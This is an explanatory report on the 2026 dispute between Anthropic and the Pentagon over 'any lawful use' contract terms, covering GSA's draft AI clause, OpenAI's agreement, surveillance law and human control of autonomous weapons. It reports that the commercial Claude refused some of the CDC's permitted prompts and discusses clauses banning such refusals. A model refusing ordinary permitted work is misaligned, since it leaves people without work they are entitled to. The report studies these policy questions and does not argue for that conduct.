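# Federal AI contracts, safety guardrails and human control of weapons: the case for and against limits in law

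## How the government buys AI models, and how the dispute began

The United States government buys most of its artificial intelligence from private companies under contract, much as it buys other software. Its purchases now include large language models, which are systems trained on vast amounts of text that can answer questions, write code, sift intelligence reports and, when connected to other software, carry out tasks with little supervision. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all make such models and set limits, known as guardrails, on what a model will do or what customers may do with it.

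In 2026 a disagreement over guardrails between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) grew from a contract negotiation into two lawsuits and a fight in Congress. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for anything the law permits. Anthropic agreed to all uses except mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

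### Where a guardrail sits

Removing a guardrail can mean signing a document or building a different model, depending on where the guardrail is. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists training, real-time safeguards and a usage policy as three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude. The contract that makes the usage policy binding is a fourth layer.

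The deepest guardrails come from training, in which a developer adjusts a model's internal parameters until it tends to decline certain requests. An administrator cannot switch off this tendency, because it lies in the same parameters that make the model useful, so the developer's engineers have to train it away. The court noted that Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model like ordinary software and must instead train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026), relaying Reuters, reported in January that the Pentagon would probably need Anthropic's own engineers to adapt the model for military use.

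Filters are separate programs that check what goes into a model and what comes out, and can flag or block it. Whoever runs a filter can turn it off without changing the model. Claude Gov, the version Anthropic makes for national security customers, has very little filtering, only a monitor that scores prompts for risk. The monitor cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see its scores.

A usage policy is the developer's written rules on what customers may use the model for. It binds a customer only because the customer has agreed to it, so the developer can waive it with a signature. The court described the policy on Claude Gov as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing, and Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

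The contract term either makes the developer's policy binding or sets it aside. An "any lawful use" term sets it aside, so the government may use the model for anything the law permits. The term takes effect immediately and does not change the model's training.

In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Waiving the usage policy alone would not have stopped the refusals, whether they came from training or a filter. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

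Taken literally, the Pentagon's demand applied only to the written terms governing a model's use. A contract can permit a use that the model performs badly or refuses. This seems to be part of what worried the government later. According to Lawfare, its stated concerns in the litigation included undisclosed guardrails built into Anthropic's products. Public statements rarely specify which kind of limit they mean. In February 2026, a senior official told Axios that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to drop the guardrails that apply to ordinary users, The Decoder reported. That could mean a new contract, a disabled filter or a retrained model.

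### How a vendor's terms enter a federal contract

The default rules for buying commercial software favor the vendor. Under *12.212 Computer software*, a provision of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (the rulebook for most federal purchases), agencies buy such software under the license the vendor customarily offers the public, as long as that license is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. Under the same provision, the vendor generally does not have to give the government wider rights to use or modify the software "except as mutually agreed to by the parties". The Pentagon's supplement to the regulation has a near-identical rule, *227.7202-1 Policy*, with an exception for licenses that "do not otherwise satisfy user needs".

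That exception leaves the most room for argument. An agency that wants a use the license forbids can fairly conclude that the license does not meet its needs, but the exception does not give it the right to that use. The agency has to negotiate for that right or buy from someone else. In the Anthropic dispute, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) records that everyone, including Anthropic, agrees the Pentagon may drop Claude and find a vendor who accepts "all lawful uses".

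The Pentagon often uses a model without having a direct contract with its developer. It got Claude through other contractors' platforms, and those contractors were the ones who agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. The Pentagon therefore wanted a clause that covered its contractors and subcontractors as well as itself.

### Which rules outrank which

A limit on military AI can be written into any of four kinds of legal instrument, listed here from easiest to hardest to change.

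| Instrument | Who can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The parties, by agreement | Anthropic's usage limits on Claude Gov |
| Agency policy | The head of the agency | Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons |
| Presidential memorandum or executive order | The President, or a successor | Executive Order 14179, on American AI dominance |
| Statute | Congress, with the President's signature or over a veto | Section 3252, on supply-chain risk in defense procurement |

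When two instruments in the table conflict, the lower one prevails. Procurement regulations such as the two software rules rank roughly with agency policy, but agencies usually have to publish a proposed change to a regulation and take comments before adopting it.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" in an AI strategy memorandum issued on January 9 (Department of War, 2026). The board has authority to "waive non-statutory requirements" that slow the adoption of AI, so it could waive a safeguard that exists only in Pentagon policy but not one written into statute.

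### In, on and out of the loop

One of Anthropic's two limits concerns weapons, and the debate over weapons uses three terms for a person's role in an attack. A loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles an area until it finds something to strike, can illustrate all three. If an operator must look at each target and approve the attack, the human is in the loop. If the drone picks its target and begins the attack by itself while an operator watches and can call it off, the human is on the loop. If the drone finds and strikes its target with nobody supervising, the human is out of the loop.

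An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. The drone is therefore autonomous in the second case as well as the third, although some people take "autonomous" to mean "unsupervised". Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not require a person to approve each engagement. Many campaigners and governments want a stricter standard, "meaningful human control", under which a person must understand and be able to direct each use of force. That phrase has no agreed legal definition.

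Anthropic's limit does not match these terms exactly. In its complaint, reproduced in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, the company says its policy bars lethal autonomous warfare "without human oversight". Read literally, that rules out the unsupervised drone, but it is arguable whether it also rules out the supervised one.

### The dispute, from the first contracts to the lawsuits

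American intelligence and defense agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025. Claude Gov's terms were looser than the public's, and by January 2026 they permitted uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and for a long time the Pentagon did not treat this as a problem. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that a Pentagon security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, while those exclusions were in force. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In August Anthropic and the General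 Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, announced a deal covering all three branches of government.

The dispute began that fall, some months before it became public. The Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to AI models, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its usage restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two. From December 4 until March 4, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued the point by email and exchanged draft contract language.

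Hegseth's memorandum of January 9 extended the demand to every Pentagon contract for AI services. It directed officials to add "any lawful use" language within 180 days, by July 8.

Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses (Anthropic's complaint gives the time as 5:01). If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier's products from its own purchases and those of its contractors. Alternatively, Hegseth might invoke the Defense Production Act, a statute for directing private industry for national defense, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude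 without the restrictions. The court later observed that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because using the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential while the designation treated it as a danger.

Amodei answered publicly on February 26. He wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted, because a few uses of AI could undermine democratic values or were beyond what the technology could reliably do.

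At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others already using it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the designation, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Agencies including GSA, the Treasury and the State Department moved within days to cut Anthropic off. At a hearing on March 24, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government's lawyer knew of no statute that authorized Hegseth's ban on contractors and agreed that it had "absolutely no legal effect at all".

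The formal designation came in March, according to court records, although news reports such as *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) often date it to February. Michael completed a four-page memorandum on the risk on March 2, Hegseth signed the determination on March 3, and Anthropic received two letters on March 4. One letter cited Section 3252, the defense procurement statute in the table above, and the other cited the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). Michael had emailed Amodei "I think we are very close here" about the latest contract draft that morning, after the determination was signed.

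Anthropic filed two suits on March 9 because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. A company challenging an exclusion under FASCSA has 60 days from the notice to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The challenge to the Section 3252 designation went to the federal trial court in San Francisco, together with constitutional claims against the President's and Hegseth's directives. The trial court ruled for Anthropic on August 27, and the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on September 25. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

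### Two separate questions

The dispute leaves open whether the government may require developers to remove their guardrails as a condition of doing business, and whether Congress should require human control of lethal weapons by statute. The two questions reached the public together because Anthropic's refusals happened to include autonomous weapons, but answering one does not settle the other.

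If Congress required a person to approve every lethal strike but did nothing else, the Pentagon could still demand "any lawful use" from every developer. That phrase would no longer cover strikes without approval, but the law would not protect Anthropic's limit on surveillance or any other guardrail unrelated to weapons. If Congress instead barred agencies from making developers remove their guardrails, Anthropic could keep both its limits, but the Pentagon could still build unsupervised weapons with another company's model or its own software. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that plenty of other vendors had never raised its concerns.

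Defense One (2026) interpreted the January memorandum to mean that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard the Pentagon applies to force in general. If the contract adds no limits beyond the law, the restrictions on AI use depend largely on existing law, which differs for surveillance and weapons. The day before the deadline, Castro (2026) argued in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* that Congress should set the boundaries for both. He cited constitutional and statutory limits that already bind the government on surveillance of Americans, but for autonomous targeting he cited Pentagon policy.

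## The government's case for "any lawful use"

Two sentences in Hegseth's January 9 memorandum set out the Pentagon's position. In one, he wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In the other, he told the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. (Defense One assigned the job to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael's post, but the Department of War memorandum gives it to acquisition.)

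Just before these sentences, Hegseth barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. He also ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, to be used as a primary criterion in choosing models. The order to rewrite contracts covers only usage policies, not tuning, which is part of training.

Hegseth's order has no exception for older contracts, models bought through another contractor, or low-stakes work, so a contract for drafting press releases gets the same term as one for planning strikes. He did not define "lawful" or say who decides when lawyers disagree. In practice, the Pentagon's own lawyers will usually decide, at least until a dispute reaches a court.

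The memorandum was one of three that the Pentagon issued that day. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes them as a coordinated push to adopt AI at wartime speed, followed by a speech from Hegseth on January 12. In May 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements with eight companies "for lawful operational use" of their AI. That wording also makes legality the test, but it doesn't show whether any of the companies changed a filter or retrained a model.

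### GSA's March draft

On March 6, two days after Anthropic received its designation letters, GSA released a draft clause for civilian agency contracts, numbered 552.239-7001, that went further than Hegseth's order. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would require a vendor to grant the government an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use its AI system for the length of the contract "for any lawful Government purpose". The clause would override any conflicting policies or commercial terms of the contractor or of a company supplying the model to the contractor.

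GSA also wrote that the AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies". It added that this did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights, the internal parameters set during training. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use-Rights Requirements* interprets the ban as covering filters and other guardrails that operate while the model is running. On that reading, a vendor would have to set aside its usage policy and remove the filters, but would not have to undo what the model learned in training.

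This arrangement has a gap. If a developer trained a model to refuse certain requests because its policy forbids them, the refusal arguably rests on a discretionary policy, and GSA had banned such refusals. But GSA had also excused the vendor from retraining the model, which is often the only way to stop it from refusing. The vendor would probably be in compliance, and the agency would still not get its answer.

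Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* calls the ban "clearly written in response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic". The timing makes that plausible but doesn't prove it. GSA put February 2026 in the clause's heading, but *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), citing GSA, dates the first draft to January. If January is right, GSA had a draft before the ultimatum but after the Pentagon began pressing Anthropic the previous fall.

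The March draft also allowed an agency and a vendor to agree, when the agency placed an order, to revise several paragraphs, including the one that contained the licence and the ban on refusals. Any lawful use was therefore the default, but an agency could accept a vendor's limit and write it into the order.

### What GSA changed in June

Contractors immediately criticized the draft's broad scope, its ban on foreign components, the unlimited licence and GSA's informal way of making the rule (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). GSA extended the comment period to April 3 and published a revision on June 17.

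The revision removes the ban on refusals and keeps the licence in a narrower form. Law firms' summaries of this change are easy to misread. Pullin and colleagues write that the irrevocable licence for any lawful purpose and the ban on refusals "are gone", which could suggest that no irrevocable licence is left, though they go on to describe the narrower one. A hurried reader could take a summary sentence in Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) to mean that the revision grants the broader licence, but the detailed account explains that it does not.

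The revised wording is clearer. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) quotes the clause, which still gives the government an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license", now "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order. The license covers the commercially available features needed for that work, "unless specified otherwise".

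Those last three words matter because an agency could define the work in an order as any lawful government purpose, and the licence would seem to expand to match. GSA has dropped the default covering all its contracts and left the decision to whoever writes the order. Vendors benefit because they can read the scope before they sign, and Venable therefore advises AI providers to watch how broadly each contract or order is written.

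| Subject | March 6 draft | June 17 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Contracts for AI capabilities, through GSA's main schedule of standing contracts | All GSA contracts under which a language model processes government data, except where the model is part of a common commercial product or incidental to the purchase |
| Licence | Irrevocable, for any lawful government purpose | Irrevocable, for the work defined in the contract or order, unless specified otherwise |
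| Connection to government systems | As necessary for any lawful government purpose | As necessary |
| Refusals based on the vendor's policies | Banned, with no duty to retrain | No ban |
| Conflict with the vendor's terms | The clause controls | The clause takes precedence |
| Changes to a single order | Agency and vendor may revise the licence and several other paragraphs together | The contracting officer must authorize changes in writing |
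| Vendor staff reading government data | Only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to incidents | Technical controls must prevent it in normal operations, unless the contracting officer authorizes otherwise |
| Changes that weaken guardrails | Vendor gives notice within seven days | Vendor gives notice within seven days |
| "Unbiased AI" principles | Vendor makes "commercial efforts" to comply | Vendor must ensure compliance |
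| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Vendors maximize use of US-controlled models; low-risk foreign components allowed |
| Companies behind the main contractor | Main contractor answers for all of them | Separate terms for developers, operators, integrators and service providers |

The rule on conflicting terms is almost unchanged. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, objects in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the rule still overrides all of a vendor's commercial terms. The Coalition wants GSA to limit the override to the security, integrity and confidentiality of government data, which would leave most usage policies unaffected. As drafted, the clause overrides a usage policy wherever the two conflict, and how often that happens depends largely on the scope of the order.

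The override creates a particular problem for a contractor that resells someone else's model. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) points out that the duties pass down to developers who may have no contract with the government. The Coalition's members reply that the large developers offer standard terms and won't negotiate them, so a reseller could owe the government a right that the developer never granted.

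GSA made one part of the clause stricter. A vendor must now ensure that its model follows the "unbiased AI" principles, which bar the vendor from introducing "partisan or ideological judgments" through its choice of training data, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) or instructions to the model. An agency may regard a model's refusal to help with surveillance as ideological even if the vendor considers it a safety measure. The Coalition complains that the standard is subjective and impossible to test for. If a vendor fails to fix a problem after written notice, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system, up to a cap.

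The neutrality rule could become a second way to challenge a guardrail. It goes further than the March ban because it covers training directly, whereas in March GSA excused vendors from retraining. Pullin and colleagues advise contractors to check how their models handle politically sensitive questions and to keep records of when a model declines a question the government needs answered.

Both drafts also require a vendor to tell the government when a change to its service weakens safety guardrails. This requirement makes more sense alongside a ban on refusals if GSA objects to a vendor's discretion over guardrails, since an agency might want to keep a guardrail and still have the final say over it.

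The clause is not yet in force. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), the June Federal Register notice, describes it as a proposal and requests comments before GSA decides what to do next. The next step could include a formal rulemaking or a "deviation", an authorized departure from the standard rules that lets an agency use a clause sooner. Comments closed on August 3, and GSA does not appear to have issued a final version by late November 2026. Pullin and colleagues expect the clause to reach existing contracts through a mass modification of GSA's schedule.

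### One usage policy under both drafts

Suppose a company called Larch sells a civilian agency a language model to summarize public comments on proposed regulations. Larch's policy forbids customers to compile profiles of individuals from their social media posts. A filter blocks detailed questions about dangerous pathogens, and Larch has trained the model to refuse to write malicious software. Larch's staff may read conversations that the filter flags, and the company may suspend a customer that breaks the rules.

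In this example, the agency later decides to profile the organizers of a protest. Its lawyers have found this lawful, and neither side has negotiated changes to the clause.

| Larch's rule | March draft | June revision |
|---|---|---|
| No profiling of individuals | Overridden, because profiling is a lawful government purpose | Stands, because the order covers only summaries of comments |
| Filter on pathogen questions | Larch must stop it blocking lawful requests | Stays |
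| Trained refusal to write malicious software | Stays, because Larch need not retrain | Stays |
| Staff may read flagged conversations | Mostly overridden | Overridden unless the contracting officer agrees |
| Larch may suspend the customer | Overridden for any lawful use | Overridden for work within the order |

If the agency had ordered "analysis of social media activity", the first row would probably change. The licence would then cover profiling, so Larch's rule would conflict with it and the clause would take precedence. Larch would have had to notice the conflict when it read the order.

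The fourth row weakens the protection that the first seems to give. If Larch's staff cannot look at the agency's conversations, Larch may never learn that the agency has gone beyond the order, and so may not know when to use its right under the contract. An automated filter could still flag a conversation, but the Coalition has asked GSA to clarify whether a person may then review it for abuse.

### Who should set limits on force

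The administration's central argument is about democratic authority. In his February 27 post, Trump objected to a company dictating how the military fights and said that decision belongs to the commander in chief. The same day, Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations.

The government's argument is roughly that voters choose the President and Congress, who decide when the country may use force and answer for the results, while a company's executives answer to its owners. If a usage policy forbids a military action that Congress has left lawful, unelected executives have narrowed the military's choices. This objection applies whether or not the company's values are good. The Pentagon would have the same complaint if another supplier refused to let its model help defend a particular ally.

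The argument is strongest where Congress has settled a question and weaker where Congress has been silent. Many of the rules on autonomous weapons are Pentagon policy, which the department's leaders can rewrite or waive. For these weapons, taking the decision away from the vendor gives it mainly to the executive branch. The administration's supporters can answer that the President is also elected and that Congress can legislate at any time.

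"Veto" is also a strong word for a limit on one company's product. Anthropic's terms did not stop the Pentagon from carrying out an operation with another model or none. They would be a veto only if Claude had no adequate substitute, and Hegseth himself had told Anthropic there were plenty of other vendors.

The government hardly needs a theory of democracy to justify "any lawful use" as a condition of purchase. A buyer can ask for the terms it wants, and Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon may go elsewhere. The democratic argument has to justify much more when the government punishes a company for declining those terms, as it did with the supply-chain designations.

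### Whether permission can work in operations

Another argument is that officers cannot stop in the middle of an operation to ask a company whether its policy allows what they are about to do. Hegseth did not put it that way in the memorandum, but his plans there show why it concerns the Pentagon. He wanted to give three million civilian and military staff access to AI models at every level of classification. Another project would develop AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

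At that scale, nobody could refer each doubtful case to a vendor. Consulting the vendor might also mean describing a secret operation to company staff without clearance. Hegseth told officials to handle "risk tradeoffs" and other "subjective questions" as though the country were at war, which leaves little room for consulting a supplier's lawyers.

This is a good argument against making the military ask permission each time, but a weaker one against a standing exclusion. Anthropic's two limits ruled out categories of use in advance, and soldiers already follow standing rules about what they may attack and with which weapons. Vagueness is the harder problem. An analyst tracing a foreign network may come across hundreds of Americans and have to decide whether the work has become mass surveillance. If the answer is unclear, a cautious analyst may abandon lawful work. The concern is plausible,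 since Michael and Amodei exchanged drafts for three months without agreeing on wording. The meaning of "lawful" is also unclear in some cases, but an officer can readily ask a military lawyer about the law.

Hegseth also argued more broadly that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the degree to which an AI system does what people intend. He gave no evidence for this in the memorandum. Accepting the claim makes most guardrails look like delays, but people who doubt it will want to consider each guardrail and the use it applies to.

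### Dependence on a supplier that can object

The Pentagon also worries about relying on a company that might change its mind during a war. The memorandum would deepen that reliance, because Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a primary criterion for buying them. To keep getting new models that quickly, the military would need its suppliers' continuing cooperation, including help from their engineers.

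Anthropic seems less likely to cut off the Pentagon suddenly than to withdraw slowly, because it has no technical means of enforcing its policy on Claude Gov. But it could refuse to renew an agreement, withhold its next model or decline to adapt one for a new military task. While the Pentagon looked for a replacement, the model it was using would fall behind those of its adversaries.

"Any lawful use" solves only part of this problem, because it removes just one ground for objecting during the life of a contract. A company that has signed it can still decline the next contract, go out of business or be bought by a less friendly owner. Hegseth's memorandum contains a better remedy. He told program managers to build systems from parts that the Pentagon can replace "at commercial velocity", with enough documentation for other companies to connect to them without the main contractor's help. If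 the Pentagon can change models quickly, no single supplier's objection matters much. A uniform contract term would also help, since staff would not have to learn new restrictions with each change of model.

### Whether other suppliers set such terms

Hegseth said that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. His remark supports the claim that military suppliers customarily let the customer decide how to use their products, just as an aircraft manufacturer leaves the choice of targets to the military.

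This is wrong as a general claim about software. Commercial licences routinely forbid things that the law allows. They cap the number of users or ban reverse engineering, and Oracle's database licence famously barred customers from publishing performance tests without permission. Federal purchasing rules start from the vendor's usual licence, and GSA would not have needed a clause overriding vendors' terms if vendors had none. In March, contractors also resisted giving the government unlimited use. The Professional Services Council, a trade group for contractors, welcomed the June draft's narrower licence in comments submitted on August 3 (PSC 2026).

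But these restrictions mostly protect a company's revenue and intellectual property. The Coalition's complaints about the June revision are also mostly about ownership, liability and duties its members cannot carry out. None of this shows that suppliers commonly tell the military which missions to avoid.

Apple's export terms for iTunes have forbidden customers to use the software to develop nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, which Apple gave as an example of uses that US law already prohibits. A lawful-use clause would not affect such a term, because the term adds nothing to the law. Anthropic's limits are different because they exclude some uses that may be legal.

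The U.S. government itself sets limits of this kind when it sells weapons. Under the Arms Export Control Act, foreign governments may use the American weapons they buy only for listed purposes, such as legitimate self-defense and internal security, and they need U.S. consent to transfer them. Many militaries therefore already operate under a supplier's restrictions. But in those cases the supplier is an elected government applying a statute, which is consistent with the administration's argument about who should set the limits.

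Hegseth is closer to being right on the narrower claim that suppliers do not exclude military missions the law allows, and Anthropic looks unusual for doing so. But the Pentagon accepted both of Anthropic's exclusions for months while it used Claude Gov, before asking the company to drop them.

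## The developers' case for keeping limits on use

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell AI to the US military, and both say they won't allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. On February 27 the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. Within hours, Hegseth and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement in principle to replace Anthropic's Claude with OpenAI's models, according to *All Lawful Use*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay on the dispute.

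Neither company objects to military work in itself. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote of using AI to defeat America's autocratic adversaries and listed operational planning and cyber operations among the Pentagon's uses of Claude. He thinks a company can help with nearly everything the military does and still decline a few uses.

### Two limits and the reasons for them

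Amodei refuses to supply weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely". That wording seems to permit weapons with a human on the loop. He called partially autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, vital to the defense of democracy.

His reason is that today's models are too unreliable. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) explains that a model draws each response from a range of probable ones, so the same prompt can produce two different answers, and some answers sound confident but are wrong. Someone who asks Claude for a summary can check it before relying on it, but nobody checks the output of an unsupervised weapon before it fires. Anthropic also says it never trained or tested Claude for this use.

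Amodei objects to using present models in fully autonomous weapons, but he wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He says Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept. Better models alone would not satisfy him, because he also wants oversight of these weapons that he says does not yet exist.

Anthropic supports using Claude for lawful foreign intelligence. Its main argument for the surveillance limit is that AI changes what is possible with surveillance of Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address". It made this argument in emails with Michael that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed. It also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

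If models became more accurate than soldiers at identifying targets, much of the case against autonomous weapons would disappear. Greater accuracy would strengthen the case against using models to profile Americans, because it would increase the threat to their privacy, although fewer people would be accused by mistake.

As the developer, Anthropic can claim to know how its model fails, but it has no special expertise on how much privacy Americans should have. Its surveillance limit therefore depends on a political judgment that many other people are equally qualified to make.

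### Surveillance that the law allows

The government can buy detailed commercial records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Amodei argues that AI can assemble these scattered records into a picture of any person's life "automatically and at massive scale".

The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that the government generally needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a customer's location history. But companies also collect location data through phone apps and sell it. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for data it bought. It also said it had given staff permission five times in two and a half years to search the American part of its location data.

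Suppose an agency buys location records for 100,000 phones in one city. The records don't include names, but they show the address where each phone is kept overnight, and property records show who lives there. One phone is at a union hall every Tuesday and was near a protest in May. The agency also buys browsing records and matches them to the same phone, which shows that its owner has been reading about bankruptcy and a heart condition.

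If an analyst needs one working day to build such a profile, profiling the whole city would take one analyst about 400 years. No agency would do that, so in practice the amount of work protects almost everyone. A language model could work on thousands of profiles at once and finish in days. The agency would have bought the same data under the same law, but that protection would be gone. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), a case about a GPS tracker on a suspect's car, Justice Samuel Alito similarly wrote that the greatest protections of privacy had once been practical.

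The agency would still face some legal limits. The Privacy Act restricts federal records on how people exercise their First Amendment rights, which might cover the protest and the union hall, and Pentagon rules restrict what its intelligence units may collect about Americans. Amodei did not show that the Pentagon was planning any such surveillance. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it.

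If that is true, Anthropic's ban should have made little difference to the Pentagon. The two sides may have deadlocked because they meant different things by surveillance. An official could sincerely call mass surveillance illegal and still regard analyzing purchased data as ordinary research. A contract that permits "any lawful use" would then allow what Amodei fears. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to restrict purchases of such data, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

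### Weapons that no statute bans

No US statute bans autonomous weapons or requires a person to approve each strike. The law of war applies to autonomous weapons as it does to other weapons. Commanders may not deliberately attack civilians or use a weapon that they cannot aim at a particular military target. But these rules set no maximum error rate, so a commander might lawfully use a weapon that its maker considers too unreliable.

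The more specific rules are in Directive 3000.09, which Hegseth can change without Congress. The Pentagon has been under orders to revise it since June 2026. Under an "any lawful use" contract, a looser directive would give the military more freedom to use a developer's model in weapons, and the developer would have no say in the change.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI accepted use for "all lawful purposes" but tried to protect its limits in other ways. It published part of its contract on February 28 and described additions on March 2. It says it has three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system.

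| Subject | What OpenAI published | What it adds to existing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | The model will not independently direct them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Little or nothing |
| Other high-stakes decisions | The model will not make them where the same rules require a person's approval | Little or nothing |
| Testing | AI in autonomous systems must go through the testing in the January 2023 directive | Nothing now, but possibly more if the directive changes |
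| Intelligence work | Handling of private information must follow the Constitution, surveillance statutes and Pentagon directives | Little or nothing |
| Domestic policing | Only as the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops as police, and other laws permit | Nothing |
| Surveillance of Americans (March 2) | No intentional surveillance, including with purchased data | A real limit on lawful conduct |
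| The NSA and other Pentagon intelligence agencies (March 2) | They need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services | A real limit on who may use the model |
| Delivery | Cloud only, with OpenAI's filters and cleared staff | Depends on OpenAI's own controls |

The weapons clause is much narrower than the red line. Because Directive 3000.09 does not require approval of each engagement, the clause seems to let the military use OpenAI's model in a weapon whenever the Pentagon's own policy would. OpenAI relies on supplying the model only through the cloud to close this gap. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon or on a device close to it.

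That argument is convincing for a drone that must keep working after an enemy jams its radio, but less so for a weapon with a good connection. A model in a distant data center could in principle choose the weapon's target and send it over that connection. OpenAI's filters or staff would then have to detect this and stop it.

OpenAI also says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. If so, the Pentagon would have to follow the 2023 directive when it used OpenAI's models, even after adopting a more permissive one. The published text partly supports this reading, because it cites the directive by date. But the clause on human control has no date and refers only to what law or policy "requires". A government lawyer could argue that this means whatever the policy requires when the models are used.

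Critics attacked the terms at once. Astral Codex Ten describes a widespread suspicion that OpenAI's safeguards had to be weaker than Anthropic's, because Hegseth had just refused to concede the same points to Anthropic. Amodei told his staff on February 27 that OpenAI's safety layer was "safety theater", according to a leaked memo that the California court describes. He was judging a competitor, and he wrote before OpenAI had published any of the contract.

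The Intercept (2026) reported that the March 2 additions followed widespread criticism that the terms were vague. The additions address Amodei's example directly by prohibiting deliberate tracking of Americans "through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". On this point OpenAI obtained a limit beyond the law, although Hegseth had demanded that Anthropic accept the law as the only limit.

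The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still allow unintended collection, which was one of Anthropic's worries. An agency could search purchased data for foreign agents and sweep up information about thousands of Americans without intending to. The Intercept wrote that the company's "muddled messaging" that week had raised further questions about how willing it was to do the government's bidding.

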